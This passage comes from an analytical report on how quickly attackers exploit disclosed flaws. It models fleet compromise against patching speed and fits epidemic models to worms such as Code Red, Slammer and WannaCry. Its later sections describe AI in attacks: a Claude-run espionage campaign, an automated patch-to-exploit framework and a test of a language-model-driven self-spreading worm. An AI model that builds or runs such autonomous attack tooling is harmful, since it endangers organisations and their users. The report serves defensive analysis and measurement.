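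The main obstacle seems to have been reliability. Germany's information security agency, the BSI, found the flaws harder to exploit than expected. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* that the operators of a Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, had joined the attacks by 23 October. They already had infrastructure, but no break-in had yet been confirmed. By then, VulnCheck had shown a way around ASLR, a defence that places a program's data at unpredictable memory addresses.

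SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that attackers had successfully attacked a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys by 26 October. Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used PHP2Shell against targets in four countries, and that 24 firewalls had been compromised.

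| What counts | Date | Days from the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Any attempt | 17 October | −4 |
| Millions of attempts | By 22 October | At most 1 |
| A break-in on a vulnerable decoy | By 26 October | At most 5 |
| A break-in on a real system | By 28 October | At most 7 |
| 100 organisations known to be compromised | None reported by late October | Not reached |

PHP2Shell is a zero-day with a time-to-first-exploit of −4 days under CISA's test, which counts failed attempts. The interval is at most 7 days under Rapid7's test, which requires a successful attack on a production system.

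The absence of a mass campaign is also hard to interpret. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world, and some organisations took their sites offline. Attackers may have failed because the exploit was unreliable or because many targets were no longer vulnerable by the time it worked. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) still asked on 3 December whether the emergency had been real or "mass hysteria". The question is weak evidence that no large wave of break-ins occurred, since it would be an odd one to ask if many had been confirmed. The safest entry for PHP2Shell is "not reached by late October", with the threshold stated alongside.

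### Incidents with few usable dates

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that attackers had run largely with its Claude models against targets including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025), the attackers succeeded in a small number of cases, and Anthropic spent the ten days after detection mapping the operation. Those ten days cover Anthropic's investigation, not a stage of the attack. Anthropic also didn't tie the campaign to a particular CVE, so there is no vulnerability disclosure date to measure from.

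PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports the campaign's best-known number, the 80–90% share of the work attributed to AI, along with critics' doubts. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure time saved. If agents did 90% of the tasks in an hour and then waited two days for a person to approve the next step, the wait would account for almost all the elapsed time.

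The zero-day that Google reported in May 2026 had an exploit but no known attack. Criminal groups planned to use the exploit on a mass scale, and Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that AI helped them find the flaw and write the code. Its evidence includes the code's textbook style and a severity score that a model apparently made up. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication but required a valid username and password, so the attackers also needed stolen credentials. Google worked with the software's maker to fix the flaw, which may have prevented the exploit from being used.

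Analysts should keep such cases in their data as campaigns that defenders may have stopped. Slow attackers give defenders more time to intervene, so leaving these cases out would make the typical campaign look faster than it is.

In November 2026, Google described a program called exploit_agent on an exposed server. Riley (2026) explains in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the program continuously compares popular web applications before and after each patch, drafts an exploit when it finds a likely flaw and runs that exploit automatically. Such a system could cut the delay between finishing an exploit and first using it to almost nothing.

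The server also held data from victims, many of them apparently French websites, so the operator had got past the testing stage. But some or all of that data could have come from password-guessing tools that were also on the server. Google had seen no fully autonomous attack systems in use when it published its previous report in September, which dates its discovery to the autumn, but the operator could have started earlier. Timestamped files like those Blackpoint recovered in the PaperCut case could date each patch, exploit and break-in, and show which tool gave access to which victim.

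### Dwell time and breakout time

Two other common measures cover what happens inside a single victim. Dwell time runs from the attacker's first access until defenders detect the intrusion. Breakout time runs from first access until the attacker reaches a second machine in the same network. For one victim, let a be the time of first access, m the time the attacker reaches a second machine and d the time of detection:

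breakout time = m − a

dwell time = d − a

Neither formula contains the flaw's disclosure date. An attacker who reaches a second machine seven minutes after getting in has the same breakout time whether the break-in happens 30 days or a year after disclosure. If breakout time fell from seven hours to seven minutes at every victim, each break-in could do more damage before anyone responded, but the campaign would start on almost the same day.

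Dwell time also falls when defenders detect intruders sooner, and it can fall because more attackers reveal themselves by demanding a ransom. A shorter dwell time therefore does not show that attackers are faster. The 312-day average that Bilge and Dumitraş found measures how long attackers used a flaw before its disclosure, possibly against many victims, so it is not a dwell time.

The PaperCut attacker took between 5 and 144 minutes to gain control of a victim's whole network, according to GreyNoise. This is close to a breakout time, but in some cases PaperCut ran on the machine that controlled the network, so the attacker didn't have to move to another machine. The figures also seem to leave out waiting, because the attacker ignored some victims for days before returning to them.

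These times are also not typical of the campaign. The attacker harvested credentials from 280 of the 440 compromised servers but gained control of the whole network at only 12 organisations, about 3% of those identified. GreyNoise attributes the delays before some of these takeovers to the attacker's inaction rather than to resistance from defenders. The attacker compromised hundreds of victims in little more than a day, so further takeovers may have been limited by how many victims the attacker could attend to.

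## Modelling how much of a fleet is compromised before it is patched

The share of a fleet that attackers eventually compromise depends on when the campaign starts, how quickly owners install the patch and how quickly attackers compromise the remaining vulnerable machines. A model with one start date and two constant rates shows how these factors combine. It applies to campaigns in which attackers choose and attack each machine themselves, not to worms, which spread from victim to victim.

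### Deriving the formula

Suppose that owners patch a constant share m of the still-vulnerable machines each day. A patch half-life of 43 days gives:

m = ln 2 ÷ 43 = 0.016 per day

From day *T*, attackers also compromise a constant share *a* of the vulnerable machines each day. Failed attempts don't count towards *a*, and patched machines stay safe.

Until day T, only patching shrinks the vulnerable group, so a share e^(−mT) of the fleet is still vulnerable when the campaign starts. After that, owners and attackers compete for the same machines. For every a machines that attackers take, owners patch m, so attackers eventually get a ÷ (a + m) of the machines that were vulnerable on day T. The share of the fleet they ever compromise is:

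final level = e^(−mT) × a ÷ (a + m)

Calculus gives the whole compromise curve. If V(t) is the vulnerable share of the fleet, then after day T:

dV/dt = −(a + m) × V

dC/dt = a × V

Starting from V(T) = e^(−mT), the solution is:

C(t) = e^(−mT) × a ÷ (a + m) × [1 − e^(−(a + m)(t − T))]

The term in square brackets rises from 0 at the start of the campaign towards 1, which leaves the formula for the final level.

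For the invented flaw, let a be 0.01, so attackers compromise 1% of the remaining vulnerable machines each day. They eventually compromise 38% of the machines still vulnerable on day 30, or 24% of the fleet. The compromised share of the fleet passes 10% on day 51.

### What faster attackers gain

| Case | Campaign starts | Attack rate per day | Fleet ever compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Day 30 | 0.01 | 24% |
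| Exploit development ten times faster | Day 25.5 | 0.01 | 25% |
| Early campaign | Day 5 | 0.01 | 35% |
| Doubled attack rate | Day 30 | 0.02 | 34% |
| Patch half-life cut to 21.5 days | Day 30 | 0.01 | 9% |

Developing the exploit ten times faster raises the share of the fleet compromised by less than two percentage points. Attackers gain far more by doubling their attack rate or cutting the rest of the delay before the campaign. Patching twice as fast has the largest effect, because it leaves fewer machines unpatched on day 30 and lets owners patch a larger share of those before attackers reach them.

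Time-to-first-exploit would matter little even if every campaign began as soon as an exploit worked. Cutting the delay from 5 days to 12 hours would raise the final share of the fleet compromised from 35% to 38%, and cutting it further to one hour would add only 0.3 percentage points. Owners patch 8% of this fleet in the first five days and less than 1% in the first 12 hours, so attackers gain almost nothing by shortening a delay that is already short compared with the patch half-life.

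Timing matters again when a campaign starts before the patch exists, because owners can't respond by patching. If it starts z days before the patch, the formula becomes:

final level = 1 − e^(−az) × m ÷ (a + m)

A campaign that begins on the day of the patch compromises 38% of the fleet. One that begins 30 days earlier compromises 54%.

### What Verizon's 43 days measures

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives 43 days as the median time for "full resolution" of flaws in CISA's catalogue, up from 32 days the year before. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, which quotes the full report, this is the time until an organisation has fully patched a flaw, apparently counted from when it detected the flaw. The widely quoted figure is therefore not a patch half-life, though it makes a half-life of 43 days look realistic. If a company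 has 400 affected machines, the measured time ends when it patches the last one, whereas a half-life ends at the 200th.

That makes the figure too long to use as a half-life, but it is also too short in other ways, because detection can come well after disclosure and the median has to exclude unfinished work. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, and a median over all cases would need at least half of them to be finished. Zafran's *Patches take weeks, exploits take hours* reports that organisations left 16% wholly unfixed, up from 12%, which implies that they had fixed the remaining 58% on only some machines.

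The rise from 32 days may also be based on different sets of flaws. GreyNoise (2025) reported that the previous edition gave a median of 32 days for edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, and 38 days for all catalogued flaws. A passage from that edition quoted by ASIS International also ties the 32 days to edge devices. If GreyNoise is right, the comparable increase is 5 days, not 11. However, GreyNoise also gives 38% as the share of catalogued flaws that organisations fully fixed, so one of the two 38s could be a mistake.

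The distinction matters because the model is sensitive to patching speed. The baseline campaign would compromise 16% of the fleet with a patching half-life of 32 days and 20% with 38 days, instead of 24%. Even slowing the half-life from 38 days to 43 would help attackers more than developing the exploit ten times faster.

### Measured patching curves

Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, has better data. Its *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) follows "instances" (one flaw on one machine) from the day CISA listed the flaw. The table compares its 2024 and 2025 results with a constant half-life of 43 days.

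| Days | Unpatched with a constant half-life | Unpatched in 2024 | Unpatched in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 89% | 60% | 68% |
| 28 | 64% | 27% | 35% |
| 91 | 23% | 15% | 21% |
| 182 | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| 364 | 0.3% | 5% | 9% |

In 2025, owners had patched about 14% of instances before CISA listed the flaw and half by about day 17. The unpatched share fell to 35% by day 28 but then took roughly three more months to halve, so no constant patching rate fits the whole period.

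The main reason is that fleets contain different kinds of machines. Desktops and laptops usually update automatically, and Qualys found that their median time to fix was consistently under 14 days. Servers and network equipment often have to wait for testing and scheduled downtime. The median time to fix one flaw in IOS XE, the software on many Cisco routers and switches, was 232 days. As the faster machines are patched, the slower ones make up a larger share of those still unpatched.

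Patching slows in the same way for well-known flaws. Follina, disclosed in 2022, let attackers run code on Windows computers through a specially made Word document. In the average organisation, 79% of affected machines were unpatched after a week, 57% after two weeks, about 16% after three months and 4% after a year. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a common framework for Java programs, the median time to fix was 49 days but the mean was 266. About 15% of machines with a 2023 flaw in WinRAR, a file compression program, were still unpatched after a year.

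To put a measured curve into the model, let S(t) be the share of the fleet that owners would have left unpatched on day t if nobody had attacked. The final level is then:

final level = a × ∫ S(t) × e^(−a(t − T)) dt, from day T onwards

For each day of the campaign, the calculation takes the unpatched share, removes the machines that attackers have already reached, multiplies the rest by the attack rate and adds the result to the running total. The next table uses the 2025 patching curve. It assumes that patching is steady between the measured points, that attacks continue until day 364 and that CISA listed the flaw on the day of disclosure.

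| Case | Constant 43-day half-life | Measured 2025 curve |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, day 30 | 24% | 20% |
| Exploit development ten times faster | 25% | 21% |
| Campaign on day 5 | 35% | 27% |
| Doubled attack rate, day 30 | 34% | 25% |

The simple model gives a total number of compromises surprisingly close to the total from the measured curve, because its two errors partly cancel. It has nearly twice as many machines unpatched on day 28, but it gives attackers less time to reach the machines that remain. The timing of the compromises differs more. In the baseline case, 38% of them happen after day 91 with the measured curve, compared with 20% in the simple model.

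These curves also have limits. Qualys sells automated patching. Its customers have at least bought tools for finding vulnerable machines, so other organisations may be slower. Its instances also include machines that an attacker couldn't reach from the internet.

Patching speed may also depend on the campaign itself. Tenable's *What is the lifespan of a vulnerability*, which covers vulnerabilities in general, found 73% still present 30 days after the first scan and about 54% after 120 days, even though it excluded those that were never fixed. Owners seem to patch faster once they know that attackers are using a flaw, although the two companies have different customers and measure time from different starting points. An earlier campaign might therefore cause some patching to happen sooner, which would reduce the attackers' gain.

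Qualys also measures exposure as "Risk Mass", the number of vulnerable machines multiplied by the days each stays vulnerable. This is the area under the patching curve. Follina produced about 33,000 machine-days in the average organisation, 36% before disclosure and 44% after day 23. Estimating damage from this figure also requires an attack rate. If attackers compromised one in 10,000 vulnerable machines each day, 33,000 machine-days would mean about three compromised machines.

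### Machines that nobody patches

Some machines stay vulnerable for as long as they run. If a share f of the fleet never gets the patch and attacks continue indefinitely, attackers eventually compromise all of that share:

final level = f + (1 − f) × e^(−mT) × a ÷ (a + m)

With f = 9%, the baseline rises from 24% to 30%, and developing the exploit ten times faster still adds less than two percentage points. The 9% comes from the 2025 data. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) puts this tail at roughly 47 million instances with "no near-term path to closure".

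That share is probably too high. Qualys counts 47.3 million instances as open on day 364 and 47.1 million as open when its data ended. The similar totals suggest that recently listed flaws count as open on day 364 even though they had been tracked for less than a year. Qualys warns of the opposite error, that a short observation period can make the tail look better than it is. The 2024 tail of 5% is safer because analysts had more time to see late fixes, and it gives a final level of 27%.

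The tail adds much less if attackers lose interest. In the simple model, a campaign that stops after 30 days compromises 13% of the fleet, or 14% if owners never patch 9% of the machines. watchTowr's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) describes an analysis of about 1,000 flaws over six years, in which the probability of renewed exploitation fell by roughly half once a flaw had gone 30 days without observed attacks. It halved again at 90 days and once more at about nine months. These figures describe flaws with no recent observed attacks, so they don't give a decay rate for a campaign in progress, but they make a constant attack rate over a whole year doubtful. Attackers can still return to such flaws, and GreyNoise found that half of the most exploited "resurgent" flaws affected edge devices.

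A very fast campaign needs a different formula. The PaperCut break-ins, for example, were far from a steady 1% a day. If attackers compromise a share q of the vulnerable machines almost at once on day T and then stop, the final share of the fleet compromised is q × e^(−mT). With q = 50%, a burst on day 30 compromises 31% of the fleet, and one on day 25.5 compromises 33%.

### Unequal exposure

Attackers don't reach every machine at the same rate. Suppose they attack half of the fleet at twice the original rate and never reach the other half. The average attack rate is unchanged, but the final share of the fleet compromised falls from 24% to 17%, because more of the attacks hit machines that are already compromised or patched.

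The share of a fleet that is compromised also depends on whether attackers can reach the machines that are patched quickly or the ones patched slowly. Suppose half of the machines have a patch half-life of 14 days and half have one of 230 days, close to the Cisco median. If attackers reach all of them equally, they would compromise 37% of the fleet. If they reach only the slow half, at double the rate, they would compromise 40%. If they reach only the fast half, they would compromise 3%. A single patching curve for the whole fleet can't distinguish these cases, so it's better to measure internet-facing servers separately from laptops.

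### Do slow-patching organisations bear most of the added risk?

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that AI will greatly increase the danger to "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have too few security staff and patch slowly. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They think many such firms have avoided serious attacks because skilled attackers were scarce and had no strong reason to target them.

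They argue that AI lowers the cost of each additional attack, so criminals can profit from firms they used to ignore, and that it helps attackers develop exploits for disclosed vulnerabilities sooner, while organisations that are slow to patch are still exposed.

The model supports one part more than the other. The table below gives the share of machines that attackers eventually compromise in organisations with different patching speeds.

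| Patch half-life | Baseline | Campaign on day 5 | Attack rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4% | 13% | 7% |
| 43 days | 24% | 35% | 34% |
| 230 days | 70% | 76% | 79% |

The slowest organisations have by far the highest risk in every column, but an earlier campaign adds only about 5 points to it, compared with 9 for the fastest group and 12 for the middle one. Organisations that take most of a year to patch are still vulnerable whether attackers arrive on day 5 or day 30, while the faster groups lose more of the protection they had.

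The model supports the economic part of the argument much more strongly. Suppose attackers used to ignore an organisation almost completely, with a daily attack rate of 0.0005, and AI raises this tenfold. The compromised share rises from 13% to 57% if the patch half-life is 230 days, but only from 0.2% to 2% if it is 14 days. Organisations that patch slowly therefore bear nearly all of the added risk if AI mainly brings more attacks to neglected targets, but not if it mainly makes campaigns start earlier.

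Even well-run organisations may not patch fast enough to escape an early campaign. CISO Platform's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the best organisations fix only about 30–40% of catalogued instances in the first week. This claim is less well supported than the overall rate, because the published Qualys figures for that week compare years rather than good and bad organisations. Fast patching also gives no protection against attacks that begin before a patch exists, as they did for half of the 52 exploited flaws that Qualys examined in detail. That set probably overrepresents high-profile flaws.

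Another objection is that attackers deliberately spare many firms to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone reply that such restraint becomes harder to coordinate as more people become able to attack, and that attackers can't reliably predict how much damage they will do. A stronger objection is that attackers don't always profit from breaking in. The PaperCut campaign had few complete network takeovers, which suggests that easier break-ins may raise the attack rate much more than they raise serious harm.

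AI could also speed up patching, which the model suggests would help a great deal. Murphy and Stone expect only limited relief for trailing-edge organisations because their problems are partly organisational. Their main example is Equifax, an American credit agency. The company learned of a critical flaw in March 2017 and finished what it thought was the necessary patching within days, but it missed an old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million people. A better patch or a faster warning wouldn't have helped, because Equifax didn't know that the application needed patching.

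### Estimating a real compromise curve

An analyst needs two sets of observations, one of machines that remain vulnerable and one of machines that attackers have compromised. Internet scans supply most of the first:

1. Use scans from around the day of disclosure to list every reachable machine that runs an affected version. Remove known honeypots. This list is the fleet, and machines that appear later don't join it.
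2. Scan the same machines repeatedly and record each one as vulnerable, patched or unreachable. An unreachable machine isn't necessarily patched, since its owner may have moved it behind a firewall or changed its address.
3. Collect dated evidence of compromise from incident reports, sinkholes and any files recovered from the attackers, and match it to machines on the list.
4. Estimate how many compromised machines the evidence missed.
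5. Divide the cumulative total by the original size of the fleet, and publish a range for each date.

The PaperCut campaign shows why the first step matters. The count of compromised servers, at least 440, is good, but plotting a point on the compromise curve also requires the number of vulnerable servers that were reachable on 27 August. 440 servers would be 44% of a fleet of 1,000 or 2% of a fleet of 22,000.

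If two sources find victims independently, their overlap gives an estimate of the total. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of victims on two lists and b the number on both. Then:

estimated victims = n₁ × n₂ ÷ b

Suppose incident responders identify 400 compromised machines and a sinkhole identifies 150, with 50 on both lists. The lists contain 500 different machines, but the total estimated from the overlap is 1,200. In a fleet of 5,000, this raises the estimated share compromised from 10% to 24%. The estimate will be too low if, as is common, conspicuous attacks are more likely to appear on both lists. It will be too high if the sources cover different countries or industries and so rarely overlap.

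The attack rate can be estimated from the same data:

a = new compromises in a day ÷ machines still vulnerable that day

If attackers compromise 25 machines on a day when 2,500 are vulnerable, the rate a is 0.01 per day. Analysts should calculate a for several periods, because a changing rate would show that the simple model doesn't fit.

Compromised machines are much harder to count than unpatched ones. Many programs reveal their version to anyone who connects, although the version number can mislead when a distributor adds a fix without changing it. Intruders have good reason to hide. Equifax took 76 days to notice its attackers, so a victim count in June 2017 would have missed the company. Installing a patch also doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside, so a machine compromised on day 35 and patched on day 40 looks safe in every later scan.

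Missed victims can change the conclusion as well as the total. If the evidence in the example includes only a quarter of new compromises, the true attack rate is about 0.04, not 0.01. For a campaign starting on day 30, the predicted share of the fleet eventually compromised would then rise from 24% to 44%. Any plausible error in the date of the first exploit would change the prediction far less.

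## Modelling attacks that spread by themselves

The fleet model uses a constant attack rate because attackers choose and attack each machine themselves. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and each new copy looks for more victims. The attack rate therefore rises with the number of infected machines, and a worm can take only hours, or even minutes, to compromise nearly every vulnerable machine it can reach.

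### The logistic model

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled the spread of Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Let c be the infected share of the machines that were vulnerable when the worm came out. K is the number of machines that one copy infects per hour at the start, when almost none of its targets are infected yet. Then:

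dc/dt = K × c × (1 − c)

The first two factors give the speed at which all the copies together could infect new machines. The last factor reduces it because a growing share of the vulnerable machines they find are already infected. The solution is an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve:

c(t) = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−K(t − h))]

The constant h is the time at which half of the vulnerable machines are infected. Well before h, growth is almost exponential, with:

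doubling time = ln 2 ÷ K

If the worm starts on one machine out of N, it reaches half of them after about ln(N) ÷ K hours. With K = 1 and 10,000 vulnerable machines, the number of infections doubles every 42 minutes and the worm reaches half the machines after 9.2 hours. With 100,000 machines and the same K, reaching half takes only 2.3 hours longer.

The model assumes that copies pick targets at random, that all copies are equally fast and that nobody patches or cleans a machine during the outbreak. K also depends on the number of vulnerable machines. A worm that tries random addresses finds victims half as often if half of the vulnerable machines have been patched.

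The worm's curve, c, starts when the worm is released, whereas the compromise curve starts at disclosure and covers the whole fleet. The compromise curve is roughly S(T) × c, where S(T) is the share of the fleet still unpatched on the release day T. If the worm infects every vulnerable machine, the compromise curve therefore levels off at S(T).

### Code Red and Slammer

*Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports that on 18 June 2001 the security company eEye disclosed the flaw Code Red would exploit. Microsoft released a patch on 26 June, and the worm appeared on 12 July, 24 days after the disclosure. This first version spread slowly because all its copies tried the same addresses in the same order, so new copies added little to its spread. Staniford and colleagues describe its growth as linear.

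A version without this fault appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. Staniford and colleagues fitted the logistic model to the attack traffic reaching one organisation and found K = 1.8 per hour, which implies a doubling time of 23 minutes. For 359,000 machines, the model predicts that the worm would infect half in 7.1 hours. The fitted midpoint came about 6.9 hours after Moore and colleagues first saw the new version.

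The model is less accurate about the peak. It predicts about 2,700 new infections a minute, while Moore and colleagues measured just over 2,000. But their main monitor stopped recording near the peak, so the true maximum could have been higher.

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total. Yet the flaw had been known since July 2002, and Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw was publicly announced.

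If nobody had exploited the flaw before Slammer, the time-to-first-exploit was about six months. The compromise curve was flat for that period and then rose to nearly its final level within minutes. Someone who looked only at the time-to-first-exploit would have considered the flaw slow.

WannaCry followed the same pattern in 2017. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, although a patch had been available for months.

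| | Code Red (second version) | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to release | 31 days | About 6 months |
| Doubling time | 23 minutes, from the fitted K | 8.5 seconds, as reported |
| Machines infected | More than 359,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Time taken | Under 14 hours | Mostly within 10 minutes |

Published doubling times need checking because they may actually be 1/K, the time in which infections grow 2.7-fold. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Slammer a doubling time of 8.5 seconds and equates this with a K of 7 per minute. At that K, infections would double every 5.9 seconds, and 8.5 seconds is about 1/K (60 ÷ 7). The paper's 37-minute doubling time for Code Red is also closer to 1/K than to the 23 minutes above. Confusing the two overstates the doubling time by 44%, which matters when comparing worms from different papers but makes little difference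 for Slammer, which doubled in under 10 seconds by either measure.

The logistic model also becomes inaccurate once a worm overloads the network. With a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, Slammer should have reached 90% of its targets in under three minutes, but its growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies competed for the same internet connections.

For such fast worms, the choice of campaign threshold hardly matters. If each infected machine belonged to a different organisation, Slammer would have gone from 10 victims to 1,000 in under a minute.

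### Why the release date matters more for a worm

An earlier start helps a fast worm more than an ordinary campaign, because the worm infects every machine that is still unpatched on its release day. The table compares the final share of the fleet compromised in both cases, with a patch half-life of 43 days. The middle column uses the same attack rate as before, 1% of the remaining vulnerable machines per day.

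| Attack starts | Attackers choose each machine | Fast worm |
|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | 35% | 92% |
| Day 25.5 | 25% | 66% |
| Day 30 | 24% | 62% |
| Day 184 | 2% | 5% |

Developing the exploit ten times faster moves the start from day 30 to day 25.5, which adds more than four percentage points for a worm but less than two for the ordinary campaign. Moving the start to day 5 adds about 31 points for the worm and about 12 for the ordinary campaign. Time-to-first-exploit is therefore a better guide to potential damage if the flaw suits a worm and somebody is ready to release one.

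The last row is close to Slammer's delay. Slammer's true share is unknown because its 90% covers only machines still vulnerable in January 2003, and there is no count of those owners had already patched. With Qualys's 2025 patching curve, the worm's share in that row would be about 13% instead of 5%.

### Recovery and patching

The logistic model has no recovery, so every outbreak eventually reaches every vulnerable machine. The SIR model, named after its three groups, susceptible, infected and recovered, lets owners clean machines and protect them from reinfection. If S, I and R are the shares in each group and owners clean infected machines at a rate μ, then:

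dS/dt = −K × S × I

dI/dt = K × S × I − μ × I

dR/dt = μ × I

An infected machine spreads the worm for 1/μ hours on average. The number of machines it infects in that time, if all the others are vulnerable, is the basic reproduction number:

R₀ = K ÷ μ

Above 1, the outbreak can grow. Below 1, it dies out. If it does grow, the share z that the worm eventually infects satisfies:

z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

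That share is 58% when R₀ is 1.5, 80% when it is 2 and 98% when it is 4. Patching before the outbreak also lowers the reproduction number. To bring it down to 1, owners have to patch a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the vulnerable machines.

Those shares are very high for historical worms. If owners had taken 24 hours on average to clean a machine infected with Code Red, R₀ would have been 1.8 × 24, or about 43, and they would have had to patch 98% of the vulnerable machines beforehand to prevent an outbreak. With Slammer, even an average clean-up time of one hour would have required patching 99.7% of them. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues found that the earliest blocking came long after the worm had infected almost all its targets.

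Cleaning a machine without patching it doesn't protect it from reinfection. Restarting a server removed Code Red, but the worm could infect the server again as soon as it was back online. On 19 July, the worm infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch. The SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible) represents reinfection by returning cleaned machines to the susceptible group.

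Code Red also provides a rare measurement of patching between two outbreaks. The worm stopped spreading at the end of 19 July, as programmed, and started again on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues found that K had dropped from 1.8 to about 0.7 per hour. Since the worm's code had not changed, they concluded that slightly under 40% of the originally vulnerable machines were still vulnerable, so owners had fixed about 60%.

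The victim counts fell much less. Moore and colleagues recorded about 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August, a drop of 23%. Over 12 days, a 60% reduction implies a patch half-life of about 9 days, and a 23% reduction implies about 31 days.

Both estimates are imperfect. Some machines change their internet address during the day, so a count of addresses can include them twice, and the August count covered 24 hours instead of 14. K can also fall for reasons other than patching, such as network operators blocking the worm. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, by Zou, Gong and Towsley, adds two such effects to the standard model: countermeasures during the outbreak and a slower infection rate caused by congestion.

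### WannaCry and the SIIDR model

The models so far assume that an infected machine attacks at a steady rate until somebody cleans it. In *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*, Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption with 15 recordings of WannaCry spreading among 51 isolated virtual machines. Each recording used a different combination of settings for how intensively the worm searched for targets.

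The attacks were irregular. The gaps between attempts from the same machine varied much more than they would if attempts happened at random at a constant average rate. Machines also went silent long before the recordings ended. The researchers therefore used a model called SIIDR, which has a fourth group of infected but dormant machines. Active machines become dormant at a rate γ₁ and resume attacking at a rate γ₂. If D is the dormant share, then:

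dI/dt = K × S × I − μ × I − γ₁ × I + γ₂ × D

dD/dt = γ₁ × I − γ₂ × D

The equations for S and R are the same as in the SIR model.

Chernikova and colleagues compared the models with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises additional parameters, so a lower score is better. SIIDR had the lowest score for 14 of the 15 recordings. SEIR, which delays the start of attacks from a newly infected machine, had the lowest score for the other, where almost all the infections came in a sudden jump at the end. In one of the 14, SIIDR scored −121, compared with −87 for SEIR, −35 for SIR and 104 for SIS.

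SIIDR fits better because it can produce a fast start followed by long pauses without assuming that owners have cleaned the machines. The dormant group doesn't change R₀, which is still K ÷ μ, but it can greatly change the speed of an outbreak. In one recording, the average estimates per time step were K = 0.16, μ = 0.11, γ₁ = 0.79 and γ₂ = 0.06. With these values, early infections double about every 186 time steps, compared with every 14 without dormancy. R₀ is about 1.5 in both cases, so it can't be used on its own to tell how fast an outbreak grows.

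The evidence for the parameters is weaker than for the model's shape. WannaCry infected only 5 to 10 machines in each recording, and the researchers caution that estimates from the smallest outbreaks are less reliable. In six of the 15 recordings, the average estimate of K is lower than that of μ, which points to an R₀ below 1 and an outbreak that should usually die out.

The researchers also inferred "recovery" from the fact that a machine had stopped attacking, so they couldn't distinguish recovered machines from those that had stopped for some other reason. And because they dated each infection from the machine's first attack on another machine, they could have missed infected machines that never attacked. The study is good evidence that irregular attacks matter, but we can't use it to determine WannaCry's growth rate on the internet.

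### An AI-driven worm in a test network

Traditional worms carry a fixed set of exploits. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine. The model is free to download and needs only a single graphics processor. It can run on hardware the worm has taken over, so no AI company can cut off access to it.

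The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The network included Linux servers, Windows systems and simulated smart devices. On average:

| Stage | Machines | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm correctly identified the flaw | 31.3 | 95% |
| Worm gained elevated access | 23.1 | 70% |
| Worm installed a working copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

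The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. 73.8% is 23.1 ÷ 31.3, so it seems to be the share exploited among machines whose flaw the worm had identified.

Only 44% of individual attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, mostly because the model made mistakes in the code it wrote. The worm made up for this by trying again from other infected machines.

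Reaching half of the 33-machine network took about five days. Guan and colleagues attribute the slow pace to the hundreds of model calls that each target required. If the spread had followed a logistic curve starting from one machine, infections would have doubled about once a day, roughly 10,000 times more slowly than Slammer's did.

The growth was linear at first, though, so it is risky to apply the result to larger networks. The next table extends the five-day result in two ways, one with a constant K and one with a constant 3.3 new machines per day.

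| Vulnerable machines | Time to half, logistic | Time to half, linear |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 5 days | 5 days |
| 330 | 8 days | 50 days |
| 3,300 | 12 days | 500 days |

Neither extension is a forecast. The logistic curve would have reached 80% of the test network by day seven, above the observed 62%. But the cause of the linear growth is unclear. All the copies shared one pool of processors, so additional copies may have slowed one another down, and they may also have wasted effort on the same difficult machines. The published curve is also an average over 15 runs, and an average can look straighter than the individual runs if they began spreading quickly at different times. Testing the same worm on networks of several sizes, with separate processors, would help distinguish these explanations.

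The shared processors could also have made the worm look faster than it would be in practice. In a real attack, the worm might begin with a single machine able to run the model, and early copies would have to wait to use it. In the main runs, the worm didn't have to set up the language model on captured hardware. When the researchers tested that step separately, it succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts.

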